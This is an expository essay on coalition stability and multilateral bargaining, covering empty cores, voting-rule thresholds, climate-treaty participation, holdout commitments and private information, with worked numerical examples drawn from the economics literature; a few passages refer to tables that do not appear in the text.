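Suppose that n parties divide a fixed sum and any q of them can impose a division. Under majority rule with two parties, both must agree, so every division is in the core. With three or more parties, the core is empty, because at least one party must have a positive share and the others can outvote it and split that share among themselves. The core is also empty when 99 out of 100 parties must agree, and only a unanimity requirement prevents this.

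A veto also makes a stable division possible. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) restates a well-known result about games in which a coalition either wins the whole prize or gets nothing. In these games, a stable division (one in the core) exists if and only if some party belongs to every winning coalition, and every such division gives the whole prize to parties of that kind. If five towns divided a sum by majority vote and town E had a veto, the only stable division would give E everything.

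The absence of a core also makes the result of bargaining hard to predict. In *A noncooperative model of collective decision making*, Rausser and Simon (1992) choose a proposer at random in each round and increase the number of rounds indefinitely. In their model, bargaining can lead to one definite outcome only if that outcome is in the core. They prove that there is such an outcome if some party's consent is essential, or if the parties decide a one-dimensional issue by majority. There is normally no such outcome when parties divide a pie by majority. They add that a party can be essential in practice without a formal veto, as a President is when White House staff choose a nominee, since they are very unlikely to settle on someone the President opposes.

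The votes can even lead to terms that nobody wants. In the following sequence, A, B and C start with an almost equal division of 100 units and accept any proposal that two of them prefer to the current terms.

| | A | B | C | Total | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | 100 | |
| First vote | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | B and C |
| Second vote | 20 | 41 | 0 | 61 | A and B |
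| Third vote | 21 | 0 | 20 | 41 | A and C |
| Fourth vote | 0 | 1 | 21 | 22 | B and C |

A majority supports each change, but after four votes everyone has less than at the start. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that this is close to the general case when a group decides several issues by majority. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other, even if everyone prefers the first. The proof assumes only that preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally.

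The theorem shows that such chains exist, but not that groups follow them. For that, somebody has to choose the proposals, and the voters have to judge each one without considering later votes. B accepts the first proposal for 7 extra units but ends up with 1, and would have voted no if B had foreseen this. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, also argue that geometry restricts what a person who controls the agenda can do. On two issues, each voter's favourite policy is a point on a plane, and a median line has at least half of the favourites on each side, counting those on the line itself. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. The smaller the yolk, the less room for manipulation. If all the median lines meet at one point, the yolk has radius zero and that point is in the core.

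*Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) summarises results on when a core exists under simple majority rule, if voters prefer whichever policy is closer to their favourite. With an odd number of voters and at least two issues, a random arrangement of favourite policies has a core with probability zero. With an even number of voters and exactly two issues, the probability is positive but falls rapidly towards zero as the number of voters grows.

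A group without a stable option can still make a stable shortlist, though it must then choose from that list. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) explains a proof that every election, however many voters and candidates it has, has a set of at most five candidates such that no majority prefers some other candidate to all of them. When three parties divide 100 units, three options are enough: 50-50-0, 50-0-50 and 0-50-50. A party that prefers another division to all three must get more than 50 from it, and two parties cannot both get more than 50.

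### How large a majority makes terms stable

If simple majorities are too easy to assemble, a group can require larger ones. *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (Greenberg, 1979) shows that when n parties decide d issues, a policy that no q of them would agree to replace is certain to exist if and only if q exceeds nd/(d + 1). The required majority is more than half for one issue, more than two thirds for two, and more than ten elevenths for ten. This result assumes that the set of possible policies is bounded and has no gaps, and that each party likes a mixture of two policies at least as much as the worse of the two. If there are only T separate options, q must instead exceed n(T − 1)/T.

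In *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, Crès and Ünver (2005) describe the worst case, on which the bound depends. With two issues, a third of the voters are at each corner of a triangle. Moving any policy inside the triangle straight towards one of the sides brings it closer to the voters at both ends of that side. So two thirds of the voters always want a change, however many voters there are.

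The share of votes required by Greenberg's bound depends only on the number of issues, so new parties make stability harder to guarantee only if they bring new issues. When the parties are dividing money, each new party adds an issue. With n parties there are n − 1 amounts to settle, since the last party gets whatever remains, and with d = n − 1 Greenberg's condition becomes q > n − 1, which is unanimity. But a carbon price is one issue whether 10 countries vote on it or 150. If each country likes a price less the further it is from the country's favourite, no majority wants to replace the median favourite. Separate emissions caps for 150 countries are 150 issues, so only unanimity guarantees stability. This gives some support to Weitzman's preference for negotiating one price, although his argument was about the costs of bargaining.

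Greenberg's guarantee covers every possible set of preferences. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, asked when at least some preferences produce a core that survives small changes to them. One voter's favourite can be such a core exactly when the number of issues is at most 2q − n. A hundred voters with a threshold of 67 can therefore have a robust core on up to 34 issues, though Greenberg guarantees a core only for up to two. For any fixed threshold share above one half, the permitted number of issues grows with the number of voters. With a threshold of 50.01%, half a million voters could have a stable policy on a hundred issues, but they might also have none, since Saari proves only that favourable cases exist.

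Saari illustrates the idea with papal elections. When a simple majority of cardinals was enough, the losing side several times produced a rival pope, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council introduced a two-thirds rule. Under that rule, a challenger needs the third who voted against the pope and half of those who voted for him. If each defector needs a grievance of his own, the challenger needs many separate issues to win over enough of them.

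Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, proved a stronger result for electorates whose attitudes are sufficiently similar. If preferences and their distribution meet certain conditions, a 64% threshold eliminates all cycles, whatever the number of issues. In *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991), they weakened the conditions considerably and showed that no 64% majority can replace the mean voter's favourite policy.

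The triangle shows why the distribution matters. Suppose the voters' favourites are spread evenly across its area instead of lying at its corners, and the current policy is the triangle's centre of gravity. For any challenger, a line separates the centre from all the voters who prefer the challenger. No line through the centre has more than 5/9 of the area on one side, so no challenger can get more than 5/9 of the votes. With more issues, the same calculation uses the triangle's higher-dimensional equivalents.

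| Number of issues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Limit for very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest vote for a challenger, voters at the corners | 50% | 66.7% | 75% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Largest vote for a challenger, voters evenly spread | 50% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 61.4% | 63.2% |

Adding parties can help here, because the preferred outcomes of five million parties can form a smooth distribution, while those of five cannot. But it helps only if the newcomers' preferences fill in the middle. A compromise among a million voters in three equally large, disciplined blocs is no more stable than one among three voters. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a stable division of money, because each party would most like to have everything, so no party's preferred outcome is in the middle.

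Crès and Ünver argue that real organisations manage with thresholds rarely above 70%, although elections involve dozens of issues, because ideology ties the issues together. They report that two dimensions explain more than 80% of the variation in members' votes in almost every US Congress. They take Greenberg's worst case, link the issues at random to a few ideological dimensions, and prove that as the number of issues grows, the mean voter's position almost surely becomes stable even under simple majority rule. This result depends heavily on the links being random, and parties that choose which issues to link might do so in a way that divides the electorate.

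### Paying groups to stay

When the core is empty, an outsider can offer the parties money on condition that nobody leaves. Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest payment that makes the core non-empty. For the groups of four and five, it equals the shortfall in the table, which is 5 units for 41 parties.

If any q of n parties can take a fixed sum by leaving, each party must receive 1/q of it, so that any q of them already have as much as they could take. The payments total n/q times the sum, so the subsidy is n/q − 1 times the sum. Under majority rule, the subsidy is half the sum for three parties and 98% of it for 101 parties. Under a two-thirds rule, it is about half the sum for any number of parties. It falls to about 11% under a 90% rule, and unanimity requires no subsidy.

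The subsidy needed to keep groups from leaving can grow faster when the parties differ. Bachrach and colleagues proved that if the parties are identical and separate groups lose nothing by joining, a subsidy equal to the grand coalition's output is enough, however many parties there are. If the parties differ, the subsidy can reach about √n − 1 times that output. Large subsidies can arise when many small groups overlap. For example, suppose that seven parties share a prize worth 1 unit, and that any of the trios 124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 and 137 can take it. Every two trios have a member in common, so only one trio can take the prize at a time. But each trio must get at least 1 to stay, and each party belongs to three of the seven trios, so the shares must add up to at least 7/3, which requires a subsidy of at least 4/3. With 993 parties and the same kind of structure, the subsidy is about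 30 times the prize.

The smallest sufficient subsidy can also be hard to find. When votes have different weights, deciding whether a given subsidy is enough is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But Bachrach and colleagues found a fast way to approximate the minimum as closely as desired.

### What outsiders do and who enforces the deal

All of these calculations give each coalition a fixed value v(S), whatever the other parties do. That is reasonable for a plant that three towns build for themselves. It fails when the towns share an aquifer, because what one town gets by leaving then depends on whether the other four keep the plant running. If they do, each of the five towns could get 22 units by leaving. A split in the core would then have to provide 5 × 22 = 110 units, but the plant yields only 100, so the core is empty. If the other four break up, as Chander and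 Tulkens assume, the equal split is in the core. The assumption that the others keep the plant running matters most where a party can free-ride on a coalition's work.

The core also assumes that a coalition can enforce its own agreements. In the three-party example, an equal split gives everyone 0.33. It is outside the core because parties 1 and 2 can leave and take 0.375 each. But party 3, left with nothing, can then offer party 2 a share of 0.45 and keep 0.30. If no court holds party 2 to its deal with party 1, party 2 can accept, and party 1, which gave up 0.33 for a promised 0.375, gets nothing. A party that expects this may prefer to stay, so an agreement outside the core can last longer when the parties don't trust one another enough to leave together.

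## Why many parties stay outside voluntary agreements

Leaving an agreement as a group takes trust, but a single party can stay out alone. With the shared aquifer, one town did better outside because the other four kept the agreement going without it. Environmental treaties often have the same structure. A stable climate is a non-rival good, meaning that one party's benefit leaves no less for the others, and nobody can exclude the countries that did not help pay for it.

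Economists study such cases with a two-stage participation game. First, each party decides whether to join. Then the members choose the terms that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A set of members is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Both definitions assume that one party moves alone while the other members stay together and adjust their terms.

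### Why the coalition stops at three

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) solves a simple case with identical countries. Each country chooses how much to cut its emissions beyond what it would cut on its own. An extra cut of x costs the country bx²/2 and benefits every other country by cx.

If b and c are both 1, one more unit of cuts by a member of an m-country coalition is worth 1 to each of the other m − 1 members. The members therefore agree to keep cutting until the last unit costs m − 1, which happens at x = m − 1. Each member then bears a cost of (m − 1)²/2 and receives m − 1 from each of its m − 1 partners, for a net gain of (m − 1)²/2. A member that leaves bears no cost, and the remaining m − 1 countries cut m − 2 each, so it gains (m − 1)(m − 2).

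| Members | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of each member | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 4,900.5 |
| What it would gain by leaving | 0 | 2 | 6 | 72 | 9,702 |

A country is indifferent about leaving a coalition of three and prefers to leave a coalition of four or more. (A coalition of two also passes both tests, because a third country would be indifferent about joining.) By leaving, a country saves the cost of its own cuts, (m − 1)²/2, but loses one unit of cuts from each of its m − 1 partners. The saving grows with the square of the membership, while the loss grows only in proportion to it.

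With other values of b and c, both the saving and the loss are multiplied by c²/b, so the parameters cancel. If climate damage doubles, members cut emissions twice as much, which costs four times as much. A departure then makes each partner reduce its cuts by twice as much, and each unit of lost cuts does twice the damage, so the loss also quadruples. Greater climate damage therefore does not produce a larger coalition, and neither does cheaper technology, which lowers b.

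The limit of three members does less harm when there are fewer countries. Three members out of five achieve 45% of the surplus that full membership would achieve. Three out of ten achieve 12%, and three out of a hundred achieve about 0.12%. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to reach the same general conclusion, that such agreements can achieve little more than no agreement would when many countries share a resource.

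### When three are too many and 200 are few

The number three depends on the assumption that countries can choose how much to cut. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, instead gave them a yes-or-no choice and found that the number of countries that can sustain cooperation varies greatly with the problem.

Suppose cooperating costs a country 4 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. One country acting alone would lose 1, but two acting together would each gain 2. A third country would bear a cost of 4 for an added benefit of 3, so it stays out and the agreement stays at two members. If 150 countries all cooperated, each would gain 446.

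Suppose that each country's cooperation costs it 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1. With 149 members the agreement only breaks even, so if one of 150 countries stays out, the rest have no reason to continue. Each country knows this, so all 150 join, but each gains only 1. The threat to stop cooperating holds the agreement together. Members will carry out that threat only if they lose nothing by doing so, which is the case when cooperation is barely worthwhile. Barrett concluded that some 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. The result holds even if every signatory always complies, because the obstacle is getting countries to sign.

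Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, argue that the prediction of small coalitions depends on the cost functions economists assumed. A country that joins loses by raising its own cuts to the members' level, but benefits when all the members then cut more in response. If marginal costs rise in a straight line, this response is large enough to sustain three members. If they rise ever more steeply, it sustains at most two. But if further cuts become cheap beyond some point, one more member can set off a large response, and a coalition of any size can be stable. This could happen where countries have several technologies with different costs, such as gas and solar power.

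The objection is sound, but it holds only under demanding conditions. In the simplest example, marginal costs must start to flatten exactly where a coalition with one member fewer would stop cutting. Beyond that point, they must rise (n − 2)² times more slowly than before to sustain n members, which is 64 times more slowly for ten countries and 9,604 times for a hundred. A coalition of three also remains stable, so countries could still fail to get beyond three members.

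### Whether free bargaining solves the problem

According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain without cost and enforce their agreements will reach an efficient outcome. An outsider who gains from others' efforts should then not prevent efficiency, since a deal that includes the outsider could make everyone better off. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that if bargaining is truly voluntary, parties must also be free not to take part, so efficient bargaining happens only among those who choose to join.

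Dixit and Olson's model concerns a good that the members either provide in full or not at all. Suppose it costs 1.5 units and is worth 1 to each party, so any two parties can afford it together. If exactly two join, each is indispensable and the outcome is efficient. Two parties on their own would both join, but when there are more, identical parties have no obvious way to decide which two will pay. If they all join with the same probability, set so that none could gain by changing its own, the chance that at least two join is 50% with three parties, 31% with five, and about 19% with very many. Dixit and Olson add that even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient outcome.

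One could reply that the Coase theorem assumes property rights, and that nobody owns a good from which outsiders cannot be excluded. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, therefore studied goods whose owners can exclude others. In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the surplus, each gains 8. But family A can refuse to contribute, wait until family B has a cable, and then bargain for access. B expects A to pay half of what access is worth to A, so B would gain 5 from buying the poor cable and only 4 from buying the good one. B therefore buys the poor cable, and A gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would have gained by contributing.

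That result assumes that a family which refuses to take part cannot propose its own contract, an assumption Ellingsen and Paltseva themselves call debatable. In a later model of contract negotiations, presented in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they found efficient outcomes in every case with two parties, whether or not the parties were free to stay away. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, in some situations every equilibrium they considered was inefficient.

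*Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) defends Coase with a model in which talks continue after some parties stay out. The contract among the others is then only provisional, and everyone renegotiates it in the next round. If the talks are sufficiently unlikely to break down between rounds, there is an equilibrium in which all parties join at once. More generally, if parties do not randomise and respond only to the current state of the talks, everyone joins within a finite number of rounds unless the talks break down first. Much therefore depends on whether a party can commit itself to staying out. A government that has just built coal plants with a forty-year life has partly committed itself in a way that skipping a conference would not.

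### Parties who think several steps ahead

The three-member result assumes that a party which leaves expects the others to stay together. A farsighted party would ask whether the smaller group is stable. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, worked out what happens when parties form coalitions one after another and correctly predict which coalitions will form later. Their model also lets outsiders form coalitions of their own.

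In the main example, each member of a coalition of s parties contributes s units at a cost of s²/2, and everyone benefits from the total. Four parties together would each get 8. If one stays out, the other three will form a coalition, since three is a stable number, and the outsider will get 9.5, so the four do not all join. With five parties, an outsider would leave four behind, and those four would split into one and three. The outsider would then get only 10.5, less than the 12.5 from joining with everyone, so all five join.

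The instability of four therefore makes five stable. Ray and Vohra found that farsighted parties all join when their number is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20, and at larger numbers that are further and further apart. In between, they form several coalitions of unequal size, so full cooperation can disappear and then return as the number of parties grows. For any cost function that meets Ray and Vohra's conditions, 100 parties form at most seven coalitions and 1,000 form at most ten. In the quadratic example, their rule divides 100 parties into coalitions of 74, 20, 5 and 1, which achieve about 76% of the surplus, compared with 0.12% for a single coalition of three.

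The calculation requires that a coalition cannot expand once it has formed. With four parties, the three who cooperate get 5.5 each. They could pay the fourth 14 to join and still keep 6 each, which would leave all four better off. Ray and Vohra accept that such a deal may follow, but point out that it rewards whoever first refused to join. Before anyone has committed to standing alone, all four would like to be the one who gets paid, and they cannot all be paid.

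The forecasting is also fragile. A party in a group of 20 will stay only if it believes that its departure would split the remaining 19 into groups of 13, 5 and 1. If it expects them to stay together, it will leave.

### Making it costly to stay out

Agreements can also make staying out less attractive, for example by varying how long they last. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) shows this for treaties that limit emissions but leave investment in clean energy to each government. A country that has invested heavily can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a lower limit at the next negotiation. Governments expect this and invest little when talks are close. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a long agreement postpones it.

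Members can discourage free-riding through the length of the agreement. If every expected member joins, they sign a long agreement and invest. If one stays out, they sign a short agreement and wait for it to return. Until then, they invest little and so emit more, which also hurts the country that stayed out. This gives each country another reason to join.

In Harstad's model, the limits on membership depend on the discount factor δ and the ratio χ between the cost of investing in clean energy and the cost of using less energy. When χ is greater than δ, a member is willing to stay in a coalition of up to 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ) countries. With δ = 0.9, that is 21 countries when χ is 1, but only four when χ is 2. When χ is low, the limit is different because a large group would lose too much by signing a short agreement just to wait for one country, so its threat to do so is no longer credible. According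 to Harstad, the coalition is also small if the timing of investment removes the hold-up problem.

A simpler approach is a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only when a stated number of countries have ratified it. If ten countries in Harstad's first example require all ten to ratify, a country that stays out gets nothing instead of 72, and joining gives it 40.5. But the other nine could still gain 32 each by going ahead without it, so the clause works only if they cannot drop the clause. The clause also gives every country a veto it can use to hold out for better terms. Barrett observed that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require. He took this as a sign that the clauses mostly help countries coordinate on joining and do little to deter free-riding.

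Members can also punish outsiders, for instance by refusing to trade with them. In the same example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving a coalition of ten, so the other nine must each inflict a loss of at least 3.5 on it. In a coalition of a hundred, the gain from leaving is 4,801.5, and each of the 99 others must inflict a loss of 48.5. The larger number of members imposing sanctions therefore does not make up for the larger gain from leaving. Sanctions also hurt those who impose them, and Harstad doubts that countries can credibly keep them up. He considers access to markets one of the few rewards available in world politics.

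If members can deny outsiders the good itself, they can charge for it. Ellingsen and Paltseva model a club that invests first and then sells access. When outsiders pay a third of what access is worth to them, and the fixed cost of the good is small, 6 of 10 parties join, or 51 of 100. When outsiders pay half, everyone joins. A larger population never shrinks the club, because members can sell access to each additional outsider.

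Finally, countries can sign several agreements instead of one. In Harstad's example, nine countries achieve 15% of the surplus with one coalition of three, and 44% with three such coalitions. No country in the three coalitions gains by leaving or moving to another. But 99 countries in 33 coalitions achieve only 4%, because each country ignores how its cuts benefit the 96 countries outside its coalition.

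### When a large group can rely on volunteers

Many joint efforts, such as petitions and protests, can succeed without everyone taking part. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied groups that succeed if at least m of their n members take part, where each member knows only its own cost of participating. They found that as a group grows, its chance of success approaches 1 if m grows more slowly than n^(2/3), and 0 if m grows faster. So if a group becomes a thousand times larger, the number of participants it needs can grow by somewhat less than a hundred times without making success unlikely.

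The exponent comes from each member's chance of being decisive. A member's participation changes the outcome only if exactly m − 1 others take part, which has a probability at best roughly proportional to 1/√m. Members take part only if their cost is below the value they place on success times this probability, so the share of willing members also shrinks like 1/√m. That share must be at least m/n, so in a large group m can grow no faster than n to the power of 2/3.

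An organisation without money or coercive power can help by asking members whether they are willing to take part. If at least m people, the number needed, say yes, it picks m of them at random. If fewer do, it tells everyone not to take part. Nobody wastes effort, and each person picked knows that the effort will fail without them. This does not change the limit of n to the power of 2/3. But when m grows faster than that, an unorganised group above a certain size has no chance of success, while an organised group's chance declines slowly and never reaches zero. Battaglini and Palfrey think that such organisations can work for groups of thousands.

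One analysis concludes that in a nation of tens of millions, success requires the power to compel people when the number needed for a task grows too fast with the population. Suppose a task needs three people out of ten, success is worth 0.5 to each of the ten, and the cost of taking part ranges up to 1. Everyone would agree in advance to choose the three by lottery, since even the person with the highest cost faces an expected cost of 0.3, which is less than the benefit. But someone with a cost of 0.8 who is drawn would refuse to take part unless somebody could force them.

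### Why real treaties have so many members

Actual environmental agreements are much larger than the simplest theory predicts. Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* report that the average agreement has 25 countries and that more than three quarters have over five countries. Some economists call this gap between theory and practice the paradox of international agreements.

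Membership alone is weak evidence against the theory, because countries may sign a treaty that requires little more than they would do anyway. In a debate that Barrett recounts, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with treaties so well without enforcement for the same reason.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a partial exception. Nearly every country belongs to it, and the phase-out was real. But Barrett argues that a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The remaining tasks were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to stop production from moving to non-members. Side payments could help with the first, and the treaty restricted trade with non-members to deal with the second. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which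 limited greenhouse gas emissions, had no comparable way to deter free-riders.

Only 37 countries took on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and one of them, Canada, withdrew in 2011. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each country sets its own pledge, which is not legally binding. Paris therefore covers more countries than Kyoto's binding targets did, but its commitments are arguably weaker.

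Harstad represents the difference by the weight w that each member's contribution gives to the other members' benefits, where w = 1 means that members do what is best for all of them together. Each member then cuts w(m − 1), again with b and c equal to 1, and the largest stable coalition has 1 + 2/w members. That is three members at w = 1 and 21 at w = 0.1. In both cases each member cuts 2, because the larger membership exactly offsets the lower weight. Weaker terms therefore bring in members without reducing anyone's cuts, as long as there are more countries to attract.

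With 100 countries, a weight of about 0.02 is low enough for all of them to join. Together they achieve 4% of the surplus, about 33 times as much as the coalition of three. But each country still cuts by only 2, while the best outcome for all would require each to cut by 99. Twenty countries that would join a deep agreement regardless of what the others did would achieve about 7% on their own, and ten would achieve less than 2%.

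Harstad uses this reasoning to explain the change from Kyoto to Paris. In the 1990s a few rich countries mattered most, and many of them were committed to taking part. By the 2010s emerging economies mattered too, and some of Kyoto's original members were no longer willing to accept similar terms. The explanation is plausible, but Harstad concedes that two global climate agreements are too few to learn much from. Critics of Paris doubt that voluntary pledges will change what governments do, and a large number of signatories doesn't show whether they will.

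## Unanimity, majority rule and holding out

Countries that take part in climate talks gain a say over the terms, and the voting rule determines how much. Under a q-majority rule, a proposal passes when at least q of the n parties accept it, and unanimity means that q = n. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock described the choice of q as a trade-off. If parties vote against whatever harms them, a decision can harm at most n − q of them, so a higher q protects each party better from the others. But a higher q also means that decisions take more time and effort, and the best rule minimizes the sum of that burden and the harm to outvoted parties.

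The extra cost comes partly from consulting more people and partly from holding out. Buchanan and Tullock, in a passage quoted by the economists Hoffer and Niederjohn, argued that this kind of bargaining rewards voters for being stubborn and seemingly unreasonable. If one also counts the deals that never happen, they wrote, "the bargaining costs might approach infinity in groups of substantial size".

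### Why the standard model predicts no delay

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the standard model of bargaining under a voting rule in 1989. Several parties divide a fixed sum. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, and everyone votes. If at least q parties accept, the proposal takes effect. If not, the sum shrinks by the discount factor δ and another round begins.

Suppose five parties divide 100 units and δ is 0.9. Each can expect 20 units on average from a new round, so waiting is worth 18. Under majority rule, the proposer offers 18 to two of the others and nothing to the remaining two, and keeps 64. Under unanimity, it has to offer 18 to all four and keeps 28. With 100 parties, waiting is worth 0.9 units to each. The proposer then keeps 55 if it needs 50 other votes and 10.9 if it needs all 99.

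All of these proposals pass immediately, at least in equilibria where past rounds do not influence behaviour. Holding out fails because everybody knows what a party would get by refusing. A party that threatens to reject 18 units is bluffing, since it would get no more by waiting.

### Demands made before the talks

In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, each party can make the threat credible by committing itself, before each round, to rejecting anything below a minimum share. The mayors of the five towns did this when they promised their voters at least 25 units, and a government can do it by sending a delegate with a narrow mandate. Each commitment holds with probability ρ, independently of the others, and otherwise lapses for that round, perhaps because new evidence has undermined the reason for the demand. All parties see which commitments have lapsed before anyone makes a proposal.

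Suppose three parties must all agree on how to divide 100 units, with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 1/2. If each demands a third, the demands are compatible and the parties agree immediately. Waiting is worth 30 to each, so a party whose commitment has lapsed will accept 30 instead of 33.3, and the proposer keeps the other 3.3.

Party A can try to capture that difference by demanding 36.7. Suppose its own commitment holds. With probability 1/4 the other two hold as well, the talks fail, and A loses 3.3 by having to wait. With probability 3/4 at least one of them lapses. A then gains 3.3, unless it is the proposer, in which case it would have had the extra money anyway. A therefore has a 1/2 chance of gaining 3.3 and a 1/4 chance of losing it, so it raises its demand. The other two have the same incentive, so the moderate demands are not stable. They would be stable only if ρ were at least √(2/5), or about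 0.63, because a party gains from raising its demand only when someone else's commitment lapses.

Under unanimity there is always another equilibrium, in which each party demands the most that the others could concede if all their commitments lapsed. With the same numbers, each demands 45.5, and they reach agreement only when at least two of the three commitments lapse. No party gains by demanding less, because to allow agreement when one other party's commitment holds, it would have to lower its demand to 27.3, which is what it can expect from waiting in this equilibrium.

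The first three rows of the table describe this aggressive equilibrium at ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.9.

| Number of parties | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement in each round | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| Average number of rounds needed | 2 | 5.3 | 93 |
| Part of the surplus left after delay | 91% | 70% | 10% |
| Smallest ρ for an equilibrium without delay | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The exact figures depend partly on whether the proposer is bound by its own commitment. In an earlier version of the model, Miettinen and Vanberg released the proposer from it. The chances of agreement are then 75%, 31% and 2%, and three parties can avoid delay if ρ is at least 1/2. They also proved that, in that version, once delay is unavoidable, each additional party lengthens the shortest delay possible in any equilibrium.

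Firmer commitments can prevent delay or prolong it. At ρ = 0.9, up to eight parties can settle without delay, because a party that raises its demand will probably wreck the deal. But if all the parties start with aggressive demands, firm commitments prolong the deadlock. This could matter for software agents, whose commitments might be much firmer than those a minister makes in a speech.

Under any rule short of unanimity, a proposer can leave out whoever demands most, so the parties undercut each other until nobody demands more than waiting is worth to them. Miettinen and Vanberg find that this happens even if 99 out of 100 parties must agree, and they cite a 2018 experiment in which proposers did leave out the parties that demanded most.

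The sharp break between 99 and 100 depends on the parties being interchangeable. An all-but-one rule would let a climate treaty go ahead without Tuvalu, but a treaty without China might not be worth having, so China could still hold out. Some laboratory evidence supports this. When John Kagel and colleagues gave one member of a group a veto in a 2010 study, that member got a larger share and the group took longer to agree.

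More frequent meetings could help under unanimity. If rounds follow one another almost continuously, commitments have no time to lapse before the next vote, and an equilibrium without delay exists for any number of parties. However, the aggressive equilibrium, in which the parties practically never agree, still exists too. In a third equilibrium, the parties settle as soon as one commitment lapses. Adding parties helps in this case, because someone's commitment lapses sooner in a larger group. If each commitment lapses once every two years on average and parties discount the future by 10% a year, three parties keep 94% of the surplus and ten keep 98%.

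Miettinen and Vanberg think their theory fits recent history. The Doha round of trade talks failed after the World Trade Organization had grown, and European Union decisions on sensitive matters stalled after the 2004 enlargement. The timing fits, but new members also brought new interests, which could have caused deadlock without posturing.

### When only the parties know what they gain

In those models, everyone knows how much an agreement is worth to everyone else. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem drops that assumption. It covers every procedure in which the parties take part voluntarily and pay for the project themselves, regardless of the order of offers.

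An example extended from a two-party case in Neeman (2004), *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, shows why the number of parties matters. Each party values a project at either 10 or 0, with equal probability and independently of the others, and the project costs 3 per party. Since the average value is 5, a large group should nearly always go ahead. Parties that gain nothing will veto any charge to themselves, so those that gain must cover the whole cost. But a party that gains can claim that it does not and pay nothing, so the most it will pay is 10 times the probability that its answer decides whether the project goes ahead.

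With two parties, the project costs 6 and is worthwhile if at least one of them gains. A party that gains but lies about it gets the project only if the other party also gains. Lying therefore reduces its expected gain from 10 to 5, so it will pay up to 5 if it tells the truth. Covering the cost requires an average payment of 4.5 from each party that gains, which is feasible.

| Number of parties | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
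|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that a gainer will pay on average | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.70 | 0.0001 |
| What each gainer must pay on average | 4.5 | 5.25 | 4.13 | 5.67 | 6.00 |

With three or more parties, the group can no longer approve every worthwhile project, and with 100 parties it falls far short. Suppose a project is worthwhile if at least 30 of the 100 gain. A gainer's report then changes the decision only if exactly 29 of the other 99 gain. The chance of that is about one in 70,000, so a gainer has almost no reason to tell the truth. The group could make each report matter more by requiring more reported gains before it acts, but it would then turn down many good projects. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that no procedure avoids the problem. They also gave an example in which everyone knows that approval is efficient, yet the probability of approval goes to zero as the number of parties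 grows.

According to Neeman, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky later showed that the probability falls in proportion to 1/√n, so a group has to quadruple in size for its chances to halve. The chance of agreement falls much faster when consents are random, as in the earlier table of towns.

The result also depends on the total cost growing with the group. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) describes work by Martin Hellwig on projects whose cost stays fixed as parties join. If such a project would harm nobody, a large group can get close to the ideal outcome. With n parties, each party's share of the cost shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but its influence on the decision need shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so eventually the share is too small to be worth lying to avoid.

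Real decisions often create losers as well as winners. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, point out that compensation from the winners' gains tempts the losers to exaggerate their losses. Their main example is American oil, where separate owners drilling into the same field do better by running it as a single unit. People generally agreed that this was efficient, yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unitised. These figures are consistent with the theorem, but they cannot show how much of the delay came from private information and how much from plain holding out.

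### Entry fees and bets

If a group can exclude those who do not pay, parties again lose by lying. In the same example, suppose the group charges 7 units for access and builds the project only if the fees cover the cost. Parties that gain 10 will pay, since they would otherwise get nothing. A group of ten needs at least five payers and gets them 62% of the time. A group of a hundred needs 43 and gets them 93% of the time, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to succeed. Growth helps here because the proportion of payers becomes more predictable.

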